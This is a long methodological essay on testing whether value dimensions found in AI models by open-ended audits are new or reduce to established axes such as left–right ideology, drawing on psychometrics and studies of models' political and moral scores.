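More data makes the problem worse, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the small association that the noisy measure did not account for. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a measure that contributes nothing would appear to contribute something. With 300 observations, correlations of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.4, the error rate was 19%, compared with 5% for a sound test. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it was 76%. Raising the reliabilities to 0.8 in the larger sample lowered the error rate only to 25%. An audit that counts every conversation as an observation could easily reach 30,000.

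They recommend structural equation modelling, which estimates the error in each measure from how closely the answers to its questions agree, then relates the underlying traits rather than the raw scores. They tried it on two rival personality tests that 604 adults had taken, using each to predict 60 kinds of everyday behaviour. One test measures the five traits of the standard "Big Five" model, and the other, HEXACO, measures six.

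Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are supposed to be the same traits in both tests. In ordinary regressions, however, each test's version seemed to contribute separately to predicting many behaviours. These separate contributions almost disappeared with structural equation modelling. HEXACO's additional trait, honesty-humility, still helped to predict some behaviours after the researchers accounted for all five of the older traits. An auditor would need roughly this result to claim that a discovered dimension adds to the established ones.

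If the auditor has only one score per scale and cannot estimate the scale's reliability, they can still run the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities. A conclusion that holds only when the left–right questionnaire is assumed to be nearly perfectly reliable should not convince the critic.

### Jingle, jangle and discriminant validity

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about when two measures capture the same thing. In 1904 Edward Thorndike described what is now called the jingle fallacy, assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley described the opposite error, the jangle fallacy, treating one thing as two because it has two names.

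Grit is often discussed as a possible case of jangle. Its proponents define it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, but in one early study it correlated at 0.77 with conscientiousness, an older trait that also covers persistence.

The critic accuses the auditor of the jangle fallacy, but could commit the jingle fallacy by treating two things as the same because they share a name. For example, the moral foundation called "authority" concerns respect for tradition and rank, but the critic could confuse it with deference to experts because doctors and professors are also called authorities. Someone who scores high on the foundation may well trust a priest or a police officer and distrust an epidemiologist.

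Lawson and Robins argue that most disputed pairs are "sibling constructs", which are related but not identical. They offer ten criteria, including similar definitions, strong correlations, little incremental validity and shared causes, and warn that the criteria can conflict. As a rough guide, they say that measures of siblings usually correlate between 0.20 and 0.60, while correlations above 0.80 often indicate "identical twins". The audit's correlation would place deference and left–right among the siblings before correction and near the 0.80 threshold for twins after it.

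Researchers also compare how each measure correlates with other variables. Self-esteem and narcissism usually correlate in the 0.30s and 0.40s, and have sometimes been treated as interchangeable. One study compared their correlations with a wide range of other traits and found no similarity between the two patterns (an agreement of −0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Antagonism towards others, for example, correlated at 0.50 with narcissism and −0.36 with self-esteem. An auditor could similarly compare how deference and left–right ideology each correlate with behaviours such as moralising, refusing requests or siding with employers.

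Researchers have not agreed on how similar such patterns must be to count as one. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, notes that Lawson and Robins suggest an agreement of 0.60, while other studies have required about 0.90. He proposes that researchers predict which outside measures should correlate more strongly with one construct than with the other, and then test those differences.

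Detecting a difference in how two constructs correlate with an outside measure takes a lot of data. Suppose the two constructs correlate at 0.40, and the outside measure correlates at 0.10 with one and 0.20 with the other. By Blötner's calculation, 500 participants are too few to detect the difference reliably, but 950 are enough. Few audits have 950 models to compare, and failing to find differences among 20 models is very weak evidence that two scales are the same.

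A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates more with measures of the same thing than with measures of other things. Desai and colleagues found that AI benchmarks often lack it. In one question from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

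When Desai and colleagues studied why some benchmarks rank models similarly, they found that a shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept. This is a problem for the audit because a search usually analyzes free text while most political questionnaires are multiple choice, so two measures of the same value could look unrelated. The standard safeguard, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, is to measure each trait by several methods and check that the trait affects the scores more than the method does.

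Two scores can also correlate when the values they measure are unrelated. This will happen if more capable models both defer more to experts and choose more moderate political answers. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability factor could affect their own comparisons, and they suggest removing the first principal component from every score before comparing them.

Models can also blur scales that are separate in people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked 37 models to answer workplace questionnaires as human respondents. On average, two thirds of subscale pairs failed a common test of discriminant validity, which compares correlations between questions from different scales with those between questions from the same scale. This was partly because models treated a detailed persona as generally "hardworking" and gave similar answers to every question that fitted this description.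 If deference and left–right merged in such data, the result might reflect how models fill in questionnaires more than it reflects their values.

An established axis may not exist as a single dimension in models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies in which the factor structure of human personality tests fitted models' answers poorly, and it describes similar problems with value questionnaires. Analyses of free text have sometimes recovered the expected structure, so the questionnaire format may explain the poor fit. Either way, a critic who tests a new dimension against left–right ideology should first show that the audited models' answers to the left–right questions correlate with one another. If they don't, a low R² is weak evidence that the dimension is new.

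Researchers often skip these checks when they build measures from text. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of social concepts and found comparatively little of the evidence best suited to showing what a measure captures.

### Screening for redundant scales with embeddings

Comparing definitions and questions by hand is slow, but language models can now do some of it. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) searches for jingle and jangle fallacies in a public collection of 459 personality scales containing 4,452 questions.

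They converted every question and every scale name into an embedding, using a model they had trained further on 200,000 pairs of personality questions. They averaged the embeddings of each scale's questions to get one embedding for its content. They then compared names with each other, and contents with each other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

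| Suspected fallacy | Similarity of names | Similarity of contents | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jingle | Above 0.50 | Below 0.37 | 340 |
| Jangle | Below 0.25 | Above 0.64 | 164 |

In one jangle pair, a "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale from different tests both consisted mainly of questions about self-confidence and self-doubt. Many other pairs were less surprising, since the scales in a jangle pair shared nearly four questions on average.

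The cut-offs come from an assumption that the collection contains between 5 and 100 distinct traits. With 5 equally common traits, a fifth of all pairs would belong together, and with 100, one pair in a hundred would. Wulff and Mata call this rule arbitrary but principled, and report that other cut-offs change the number of suspected fallacies but not the balance between the two kinds. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) repeats the criticism that the threshold is largely arbitrary. The method is therefore better for listing possible fallacies than for deciding any one case.

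Similar text is also an imperfect guide to how people answer. For scales the model had not seen in training, the correlations it predicted from the text correlated at about 0.63 with the actual correlations when their signs were ignored. Ignoring the sign is a serious limitation for politics, where statements for and against free markets use much the same words. *What are we really measuring?* argues that shared vocabulary also shapes the factors that psychologists find in people's answers. If so, embeddings and questionnaires could agree because of wording alone.

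An auditor could still use this approach to check the names that a search produces. The software package *semanticfa* (2026) automates the comparison of names with contents. It can also define an axis by subtracting the embedding of one pole from that of the other, and score questions along it. If the poles were "trust the expert" and "trust your own judgment", the auditor could see which questions from established instruments lie near each end.

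Such a test would probably show that deference to experts has little in common with statements about free markets and somewhat more with statements about authority. Because this would be evidence only about meaning, it could not show whether models that defer to experts also lean left.

### A pro-market model that rejects authority

Suppose only 20 models exist. Ten favour both free markets and strong authority, and the other ten favour neither. A search returns a market scale and an authority scale, and every model scores the same on both. Then a developer builds a twenty-first model that favours free markets but rejects strong authority.

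The two values had different meanings even when there were only 20 models, and the new model only made the difference easier to notice. Philosophers point out that even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys".

The scales were statistically completely redundant among the first 20 models. Adding the new model lowers their correlation from 1 to 0.91 and their shared variance from 100% to 83%. Many researchers would still call the scales redundant, which shows how little we can infer from a high R² about cases missing from the sample.

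The authority score used to add nothing to a forecast if you already knew the market score, but it is now essential for forecasting one new model. When asked whether the police should have wider powers, that model will probably give the opposite answer to the one you would predict from its market score.

What we can conclude about causes from the new model depends on how the developer built it. If the developer trained it only to favour markets and its views on authority didn't change, the two values probably don't have a common cause in models of that kind. If the model first favoured both and the developer then had to train away its support for authority, the link may be real but possible to override.

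Survey data from Malka and colleagues suggest that the combination is not unusual among people. *Is the myth of left-wing authoritarianism itself a myth?* found that authoritarianism went with conservatism in much of western Europe and South America, but with liberalism in many other countries.

A few companies built the 20 models, so the perfect correlation between the two values may reflect those companies' habits. Anyone claiming statistical redundancy should therefore state which models were tested and when. Ideally, the auditor would also look for a counterexample by trying to prompt or train a model to hold one value without the other.

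### New to the instrument, the auditor or the literature

Part of the disagreement between the auditor and the critic may be about what "new" means. A dimension is new to an instrument if the instrument's questions don't capture it. Deference to doctors could easily be new to the political compass in this sense, even if researchers have already written about it.

A dimension is new to an auditor who did not know about it or did not expect to find it in the model. For example, an auditor who had only used left–right tests might be surprised that a model gives great weight to purity, although psychologists have measured purity for years.

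A dimension is new to the literature only if no published axis matches it, alone or in combination with others. Novelty is the hardest claim to support, because the auditor has to compare the dimension with many instruments, including some from distant fields. For instance, surveys already measure trust in experts, so a scale that captures it might be well known to people who study attitudes to science, even if left–right ideology could not explain it.

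*Position* (2025) argues against judging AI with tests designed for humans. It predicts that some traits of language models will overlap with human ones and that others may be entirely new. It also cautions that a model's score on a human test may not reflect the trait the test measures in people. Even a close match between a discovered dimension and the authority foundation would therefore not show that the model respects authority as a person does.

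An audit can be useful even if it only finds a dimension already known in the literature. If a developer believed its reward model was neutral and an audit shows that it favours one side of the left–right axis, the developer has learned something important about the product. A known dimension may also be easier to act on than a new one, because the developer can use an existing questionnaire to check whether retraining has fixed the problem.

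## Translating a discovered cluster into an established instrument

The comparisons so far require two scores for every model, one for deference and one for left–right ideology. An open-ended search produces at most the deference score. It may return a group of answers, a list of high-scoring words or a direction in embedding space, while an established instrument requires a respondent who can choose between "agree" and "disagree". The auditor has to translate the search output into a form the instrument can score, and the result can depend on the method: the same dimension may match a known axis under one translation but not another.

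Researchers mainly translate a discovered cluster into an established instrument in five ways. They give the models the instrument's own questions, count words from a published list, sort texts into the categories of a political coding scheme, have a language model rate the texts, or place the models in a space fitted to data from people.

### Giving models an established questionnaire

The most direct method is to have the models answer an established questionnaire and correlate the results with their scores on the discovered scale. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this for personality rather than politics. Contreras wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. A factor analysis of 240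 of the questions produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The models also took a Big Five personality test. None of the 25 correlations between a factor and a Big Five trait remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and Contreras concludes that the factors are distinct from the Big Five.

Twenty-five models are too few to support that conclusion. The largest correlation was 0.53, and with this correction only correlations of about 0.59 or more would have been significant. A factor could therefore share a third of its variance with a personality trait and still be classed as new. Matching by name would be no safer, because Contreras's "deference" covers staying within the scope of a request and withholding judgment, which has little to do with trusting doctors.

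Contreras also had 151 people rate samples of the models' free-text answers for the same five traits, to check whether the models behave as they describe themselves. The average correlation between these ratings and the models' self-descriptions was 0.09, and only verbosity, at 0.40, came close to a match. A cluster found in free text may therefore fail to match a questionnaire because the models describe themselves inaccurately.

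Concrete cases avoid some of this. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with those Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity (also called purity). The human baseline makes the scores easier to interpret, but the researchers still chose the foundations in advance.

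A match on average answers can also be misleading. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. When one of them, a Mistral model, reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as one Western country's are to another's. But the correlations between its answers were unlike those of any country. By Libovický's measure of the difference in these correlations, human populations differ from each other by 0.64 to 0.95, and the model differed from Americans by 1.62.

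This is another reason to doubt that a score means the same thing for a model as it does for a person. Some of the gap may be noise, since Libovický calculated the model's correlations across repeated runs, and there were probably far fewer runs than the 2,596 Americans in the survey.

### Counting words from a dictionary

In psychology, a dictionary is a list of words that experts have assigned to a concept and that researchers count or score in a text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma.

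Their work grew out of an open search in 2025, when Christian and others asked the same ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word or a fragment of one) in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how the rankings differed. One Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

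To test whether this was part of a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues used two dictionaries. The first covers the "Big Two" of social psychology: agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). The second covers the five original moral foundations. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and scored only words from the dictionaries, 263 for the Big Two and 2,040 for the foundations.

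| Words for | Ranked higher as the best thing by | Ranked higher as the worst thing by |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based models | Gemma-based models |
| Communion | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | No significant difference |
| Authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |
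| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models |

The group averages for agency and communion were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), a moderate gap with a lot of overlap between the groups.

The last column is a useful check because a model that values authority should rank "obedience" high as the best thing and low as the worst. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma-based models did as both best and worst, which looks more like a tendency to choose those words as answers than a view about authority. Only agency, communion and care pass this test.

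Although the original search was open, only words in the dictionaries could affect the main result after translation, and each counted towards a category that psychologists had already named. The Big Two dictionary, for example, counts "freedom" as agency. A political dictionary might have grouped it with free markets or personal liberty, and the same finding would then have looked like one of the political compass axes.

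The researchers also had to decide which words to include. The Big Two dictionary contains stems such as "win*", which a program could complete as "winter" or "wing", so they wrote out plausible completions by hand. For the moral foundations, they used the "virtue" words and left out the "vice" words.

Ranking the whole vocabulary reveals high-scoring tokens that the dictionaries miss. Of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models, an average of 5 were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. On average, that leaves five of the top ten tokens for the Gemma-based models and four for the Llama-based models in neither category.

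Christian and colleagues also compared the underlying language models directly, without a word list. For each of 85,517 tokens that both could produce, they calculated:

- score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma answers with the token and q is the probability that Llama does. If Gemma answers "Love" half the time and Llama a tenth of the time, the score is 0.3 × log 0.2, or about −0.48. The first factor keeps the score near zero for tokens that both models almost never produce. For example, a token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama has a ratio of 1,000, but its score is practically zero.

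In the comparison of two small models, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above the marker for bold type. Across 21 pairings of larger and smaller models, "Love" was always in the bottom two, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17. Because nobody chose the words, these rankings are much stronger evidence than the dictionary scores that the contrast is one of the main differences between the two families.

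The same ranking suggests that "agency versus communion" is an incomplete name. "Beauty", "Information", "Knowledge" and "Discovery" also ranked near the top, as did "Friend", which sounds like communion. "Hope" and "Life" ranked near the bottom. Someone without the dictionary might have called the scale "freedom and discovery versus love and hope".

The gap seems to come largely from the base models. When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data, the gap narrowed but remained after about 77,000 preferences, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained.

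Dictionaries are also imprecise for longer texts. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that they identify moral content less precisely than pretrained language models. *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites research that found an inconsistent link, even in people, between using a foundation's words and caring about that foundation.

### Coding schemes and language-model judges

A political coding scheme assigns whole statements, rather than words, to categories such as "expand welfare" or "law and order", and counts each category as left, right or neither. A text's score can be the percentage of right-wing statements minus the percentage of left-wing ones. Buyl and colleagues adapted such a scheme to tag the political figures that language models described.

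Suppose the audit's cluster contains 100 statements that defer to experts. A coder puts 6 in right-wing categories, 14 in left-wing ones and 80 in neither, for a score of −8. A party manifesto with 46 right-wing and 54 left-wing statements would get the same score. The 80 unclassified statements are the best evidence that the cluster is about something other than left–right ideology, but reporting only the −8 leaves them out.

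Language models can do this coding much faster, or skip the categories and rate each text on a left–right scale. They are fairly good at recognising a stated position. Debevc and colleagues had models respond to the Political Compass statements in free text, then had the same models convert each response to one of the four options. Where the text ended with an explicit stance and the conversion was clear, the option matched the stance 95% of the time, or 75% for the smallest model.

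Texts without a stated position are harder to rate. A judge that has to return a number will score even apolitical text, such as advice about a sore knee. If the advice defers to experts, the judge may rate it as left-wing because it learned, from the same kind of text as the audited model, that such deference goes with voting Democratic. That rating would confirm an association in the training data without showing that the audited model holds any left-wing views. Letting the judge answer "not political" would help.

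Contreras found some evidence that language-model judges and the models they rate share tendencies that people don't. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was barely significant in a single test, so the test needs repeating, but the result is still a reason to check a sample of any judge's ratings against people's.

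### Placing models in a space fitted on people

In the fifth method, projection, the researcher runs a principal component analysis on people's answers to a set of questions, then calculates where a model's answers fall on the same components.

Imagine a parliament that disagrees about a minimum wage and limits on immigration, but whose members all answer 50 out of 100 when asked whether expert advice should bind the government. The analysis finds one component, with equal and opposite weights on the first two questions and no weight on the third:

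- position = 0.71 × (wage answer − 50) − 0.71 × (immigration answer − 50)

| | Minimum wage | Immigration limits | Binding expert advice | Position | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing member | 100 | 0 | 50 | 71 | 0 |
| Right-wing member | 0 | 100 | 50 | −71 | 0 |
| Model A | 75 | 25 | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| Model B | 75 | 25 | 100 | 35 | 50 |

Both models have moderately left-wing positions on the left–right axis. Model B's view of experts accounts for two thirds of its squared distance from the average member but doesn't affect its position on that axis. Any model projected onto a known axis gets a position on it, so only the residual, the part the projection leaves out, can reveal something new.

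Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, applied this method to real politicians, using their answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler fitted components to the answers of 184 National Council members to 67 policy questions, and only afterwards placed 66 language models in the resulting space. On the first component, the six main parties fell almost exactly in their accepted left–right order. All the models fell in one small region to the left of the parliamentary average.

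The first two components captured 66.8% of the variation among the politicians, but Barmettler gives no equivalent figure for the models. The models may therefore differ from politicians, or from one another, in ways the map does not show. One reason to suspect this is that the models varied less along the left–right component than the members of most single parties did.

Barmettler replaced each missing answer with the midpoint, 50, so a model that refused every question would still have appeared on the map. The study therefore excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. The leftward shift remained when Barmettler replaced missing answers with other values.

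The same answers put the models closest to different parties depending on the method. On the map, the centre of the group of models was closest to two moderate parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre. When Barmettler instead calculated how often models and politicians agreed, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, which are further to the left.

The results changed more when Barmettler replaced the questionnaire with 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Eight leading models read the official summary of each proposal in German and voted yes or no, and Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. On the questionnaire, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre, but in the referendums they agreed with the Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. The link between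 a party's position on the left–right scale and the models' agreement with it shifted in the same direction for all eight models.

A model's position on the map did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (correlation −0.25), but with only eight models so close together on the map, any relationship would have been hard to detect.

Two of the eight models voted no almost regardless of the proposal. One of them, xAI's Grok, rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. This looks like a reluctance to change anything, which is a different value from centrism. But left-wing parties recommended change more often, so comparing the votes with party recommendations makes a model with this reluctance look further right. This reluctance cannot explain the whole shift, because the other six models voted yes about as often as no.

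Memorization is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4's answers matched the outcome in 97.9% of the referendums, and many of the results were probably in its training data. Barmettler replies that memorized results would not determine which party a model agrees with. That is true only if the parties win equally often, because a model that repeats memorized results will look centrist if centrist parties are usually on the winning side. Two models had enough votes after their release for a comparison, and they matched the public slightly less often on those votes, but there were only eight for each model.

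Instruments can disagree about human politicians as well as machines. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes that the choice of data and assumptions can produce very different positions for politicians.

Endorsing a value can move a model along a political axis whose questions seem to have little to do with that value. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of answers to a moral questionnaire, told them that these were their own views, and then gave them the political compass test. Endorsing care instead of rejecting it moved the models an average of 5.8 points to the left on the economic axis, although the care questions are about suffering, not taxes. Endorsing authority moved them 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. If an auditor matches a cluster to both "authority" and the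 compass's social axis, the two matches are therefore not fully independent confirmations.

Projection can also work inside a model. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read scenarios about each moral foundation, then subtracted its average activity for breaches of ordinary social convention to get one direction per foundation. They then picked the sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction. Adding these features to the model's activity shifted its moral judgments. However, the method always selects a closest feature, even when the match is poor, and it cannot identify a value that the theory omits.

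Even the residual can miss a new value if none of the questions touch on it. All 67 Swiss questions concern public policy, so a model could always side with doctors against patients without this affecting its answers.

### How far models' scores depend on the test

Any of these comparisons is only as good as the scores, and recent studies have found that models' political scores depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the political compass in three languages. These are the economic scores, where lower means further left:

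| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Every model is left of centre in every language, so the general lean looks reliable. But a test of reduction depends on the differences between models, and these are small enough for a change of language to reorder the models. The English and French columns have a correlation of about −0.02, and four or five of the ten pairs of models change order from English to Spanish or French, depending on the axis. Some of these reversals mean little, since the three OpenAI models are within 0.06 points of each other in English.

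Poor translation is not the main reason scores shift between languages. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with fresh machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. Scores also varied by language on a different political questionnaire, but some of the shifts changed size or direction.

Other features of the test matter too:

- **Wording and retraining.** Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that rephrasing the prompt moved the scores of four small models. So did further training, and politically neutral text shifted scores about as often as political text did.
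- **Answer order.** Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model which always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social one, which looks like a clear authoritarian leaning.
- **The person asking.** *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which scores changed with the stated identity of the questioner, while the questions stayed the same.

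Kamal and colleagues found that sampling settings had little effect on compass scores. In Libovický's survey experiment, however, the Mistral model was about as close to Americans as another Western country is when its answers were sampled randomly, but further from them than Iran is when only its most likely answers were used.

A central score is especially hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, which cancels out habits such as always picking the first. Their smallest model then landed near the centre of the compass, although it had no measurable position. Its individual answers leaned left or right no more consistently than coin flips would.

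Some studies found more stability. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that a model's stance stayed the same under every prompting method in 118 of 216 cases. Barmettler cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in scores, while phrasing explained less than 2%. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five European languages. That work kept only the six of its 15 models that passed robustness tests, which may explain much of the contrast.

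Unstable scores can hide a real match. Suppose deference and left–right ideology have a true correlation of 0.9. With the reliabilities from the earlier example, the auditor would observe 45% shared variance. If the left–right questionnaire's reliability fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the observed shared variance would drop to 19%, and deference would look like a mostly new dimension.

Instability can also create a false match. If the first option is the deferential answer on one questionnaire and the right-wing answer on the other, models that tend to pick first options will score as both deferential and right-wing.

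The correction for unreliability helps only if the auditor estimates reliability by varying the wording, language and answer format, as well as repeating the questionnaire. The models in Contreras's study gave almost the same self-descriptions every time they answered the same questions, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. But when Contreras measured the same traits with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. An auditor who only repeated the original questionnaire would conclude that the scores needed almost no correction.

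## How much of models' political variation lies on a left–right axis

If models' answers to political questionnaires are unreliable, a researcher can avoid asking for opinions. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and recorded whom the models portrayed favourably. They first posted their paper, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, in October 2024, when most studies asked models for their opinions directly.

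The largest difference found among models seems to be mainly cultural, and language and region account for much of it. It also resembles a split along the left–right axis, so a critic could cite it as proof that open searches rediscover that axis, but the cultural explanation weakens this argument. Later work on American politics suggests that models lean left as a group, while their differences from one another follow the left–right axis only loosely.

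### Nineteen models describe political figures

Buyl and colleagues gave each model a plain prompt, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, attributed it to "someone", and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of Snowden from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this in the six official languages of the United Nations, using only those each model supports. This gave 77 combinations of model and language, which they call respondents.

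GPT-4 then read each figure's English Wikipedia summary and assigned tags from a list of 61, such as "environmentalism" or "free market". Averaging each respondent's ratings of the figures with a given tag produced 61 numbers per respondent, which a principal component analysis reduced to fewer dimensions.

| Component | Share of variation | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.7% | Progressive pluralism | Conservative nationalism |
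| Second | 11.3% | Criticism of China | A multipolar, free-market world order |
| All others | 34.0% | | |

The answers date from November and December 2024 and come from models that are now two years old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What the 54.7% measures

Buyl and colleagues collected open-ended descriptions, but they tagged them with categories adapted from the Manifesto Project, a scheme that political scientists built to code party programmes. They chose it because they thought dividing the figures on their list into left-wing and right-wing would be too Western. The components can still only be combinations of these tags. None of the tags they mention covers deference to experts (the nearest is "professionals"), so a model that always praised people who follow expert advice would not stand out. They spot-checked the tags but did not validate them systematically, and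 they acknowledge that biased tagging would influence which patterns they can find.

The percentage also describes ratings averaged by tag, not ratings of individual people. Averaging removes any disagreement about two figures who share a tag, much as country averages remove disagreement among citizens.

Overlap between tags inflates the first component a little further. Even if all ratings were independent, the averages of two tags that each covered 100 figures and shared 10 would correlate at 0.10. If all 61 tags overlapped by that much, the first component would account for 11% of the variation, compared with under 2% without overlap. That is far below 54.7%, so most of the first component must come from real regularities in the ratings.

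One of those regularities could be general warmth, since a model that writes kindly about everyone raises all 61 of its averages. When Buyl and colleagues compare languages, they subtract each language's overall average to remove this effect, and a reanalysis of their public data should do the same for each respondent. Warmth is unlikely to fully explain the first component, because that component has progressive themes at one end and nationalist ones at the other.

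The study also discarded about 14% of the descriptions because the model refused or its text did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. For example, YandexGPT only gave a link to search results when asked in Russian about Hunter Biden. Avoiding certain people might be its own value dimension, which this analysis could not have found.

### Whether "progressive versus nationalist" is left–right

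The first component captures the cultural half of left–right much better than the economic half. Responses in Arabic and Russian both lie towards the nationalist end, but the Arabic ones were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets and the Russian ones to figures tagged with nationalisation. Free markets instead help define the second component, which the method makes uncorrelated with the first.

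The progressive end mixes left-wing and right-wing themes, as classified by the Manifesto Project's standard left–right index. The index counts "peace" as left-wing, and both "freedom and human rights" and "civic-mindedness" as right-wing. Responses in English, French and Spanish, which lie towards the progressive end, favoured figures with all three tags.

This arrangement also appears in human surveys, where Malka and colleagues found that cultural and economic conservatism often do not go together. The first component may be closer to the Inglehart–Welzel axis of survival versus self-expression, since its progressive end combines tolerance of minorities with civic participation. If so, it would reduce to an established axis, though not the one the critic named. This is only a guess from the labels, and testing it would require scoring the same models on both the component and the Inglehart–Welzel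 axis.

Respondents using Western languages lie on one side of the first component and the rest lie on the other, and developers' home regions divide in a similar way. An auditor who compares models in English needs to know the component's share of the variation among models answering in the same language. If, say, 40 of the 54.7 percentage points came from gaps between languages, that share would be only about a quarter (14.7 of the remaining 60 points).

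Other studies, which use the political compass, also find that language matters. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences between languages within each model, and more such differences in larger models. The gaps themselves may not be larger, because a gap of the same size is easier to detect if larger models answer more consistently when the wording changes. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant in all three languages tested, English, French and Spanish. Buyl and colleagues found these languages to be strongly correlated, so the result is little evidence about Arabic or Russian.

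Some evidence suggests that the contrast survives within a single language. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. However, Buyl and colleagues chose these two models because they were furthest apart on the map, so they were bound to differ in roughly the way the map shows. Repeating the component analysis on the English responses alone would be a fairer test.

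Another possible explanation for part of the pattern, and a less ideological one, is that models favour their own government's side in foreign affairs. This is consistent with how Chinese models answering in Chinese differed from American models answering in English. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders and less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians. To test whether models favour their own government or nationalists in general, a researcher could compare how they rate nationalists from countries with no stake in the dispute.

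### Models among legislators, justices and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) places models on scales where American politicians and voters already have positions. The 2026 version covers 43 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

| Comparison group | What the models answered | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | Mostly between the two parties |
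| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases since 2006 | Left of the moderate conservatives |
| 60,000 voters | 46 survey questions from 2022 | All on the Democratic side |

Aldahoul and colleagues prompted each model to pretend to be a member of the House, a Supreme Court judge or a voter. For Congress, they used a two-dimensional version of NOMINATE.

Some models rank near the liberal end of one scale and the conservative end of another, whereas a single left–right axis should order them similarly on every scale. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern.

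Positions on separate issues are also mixed. On the scale below, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican.

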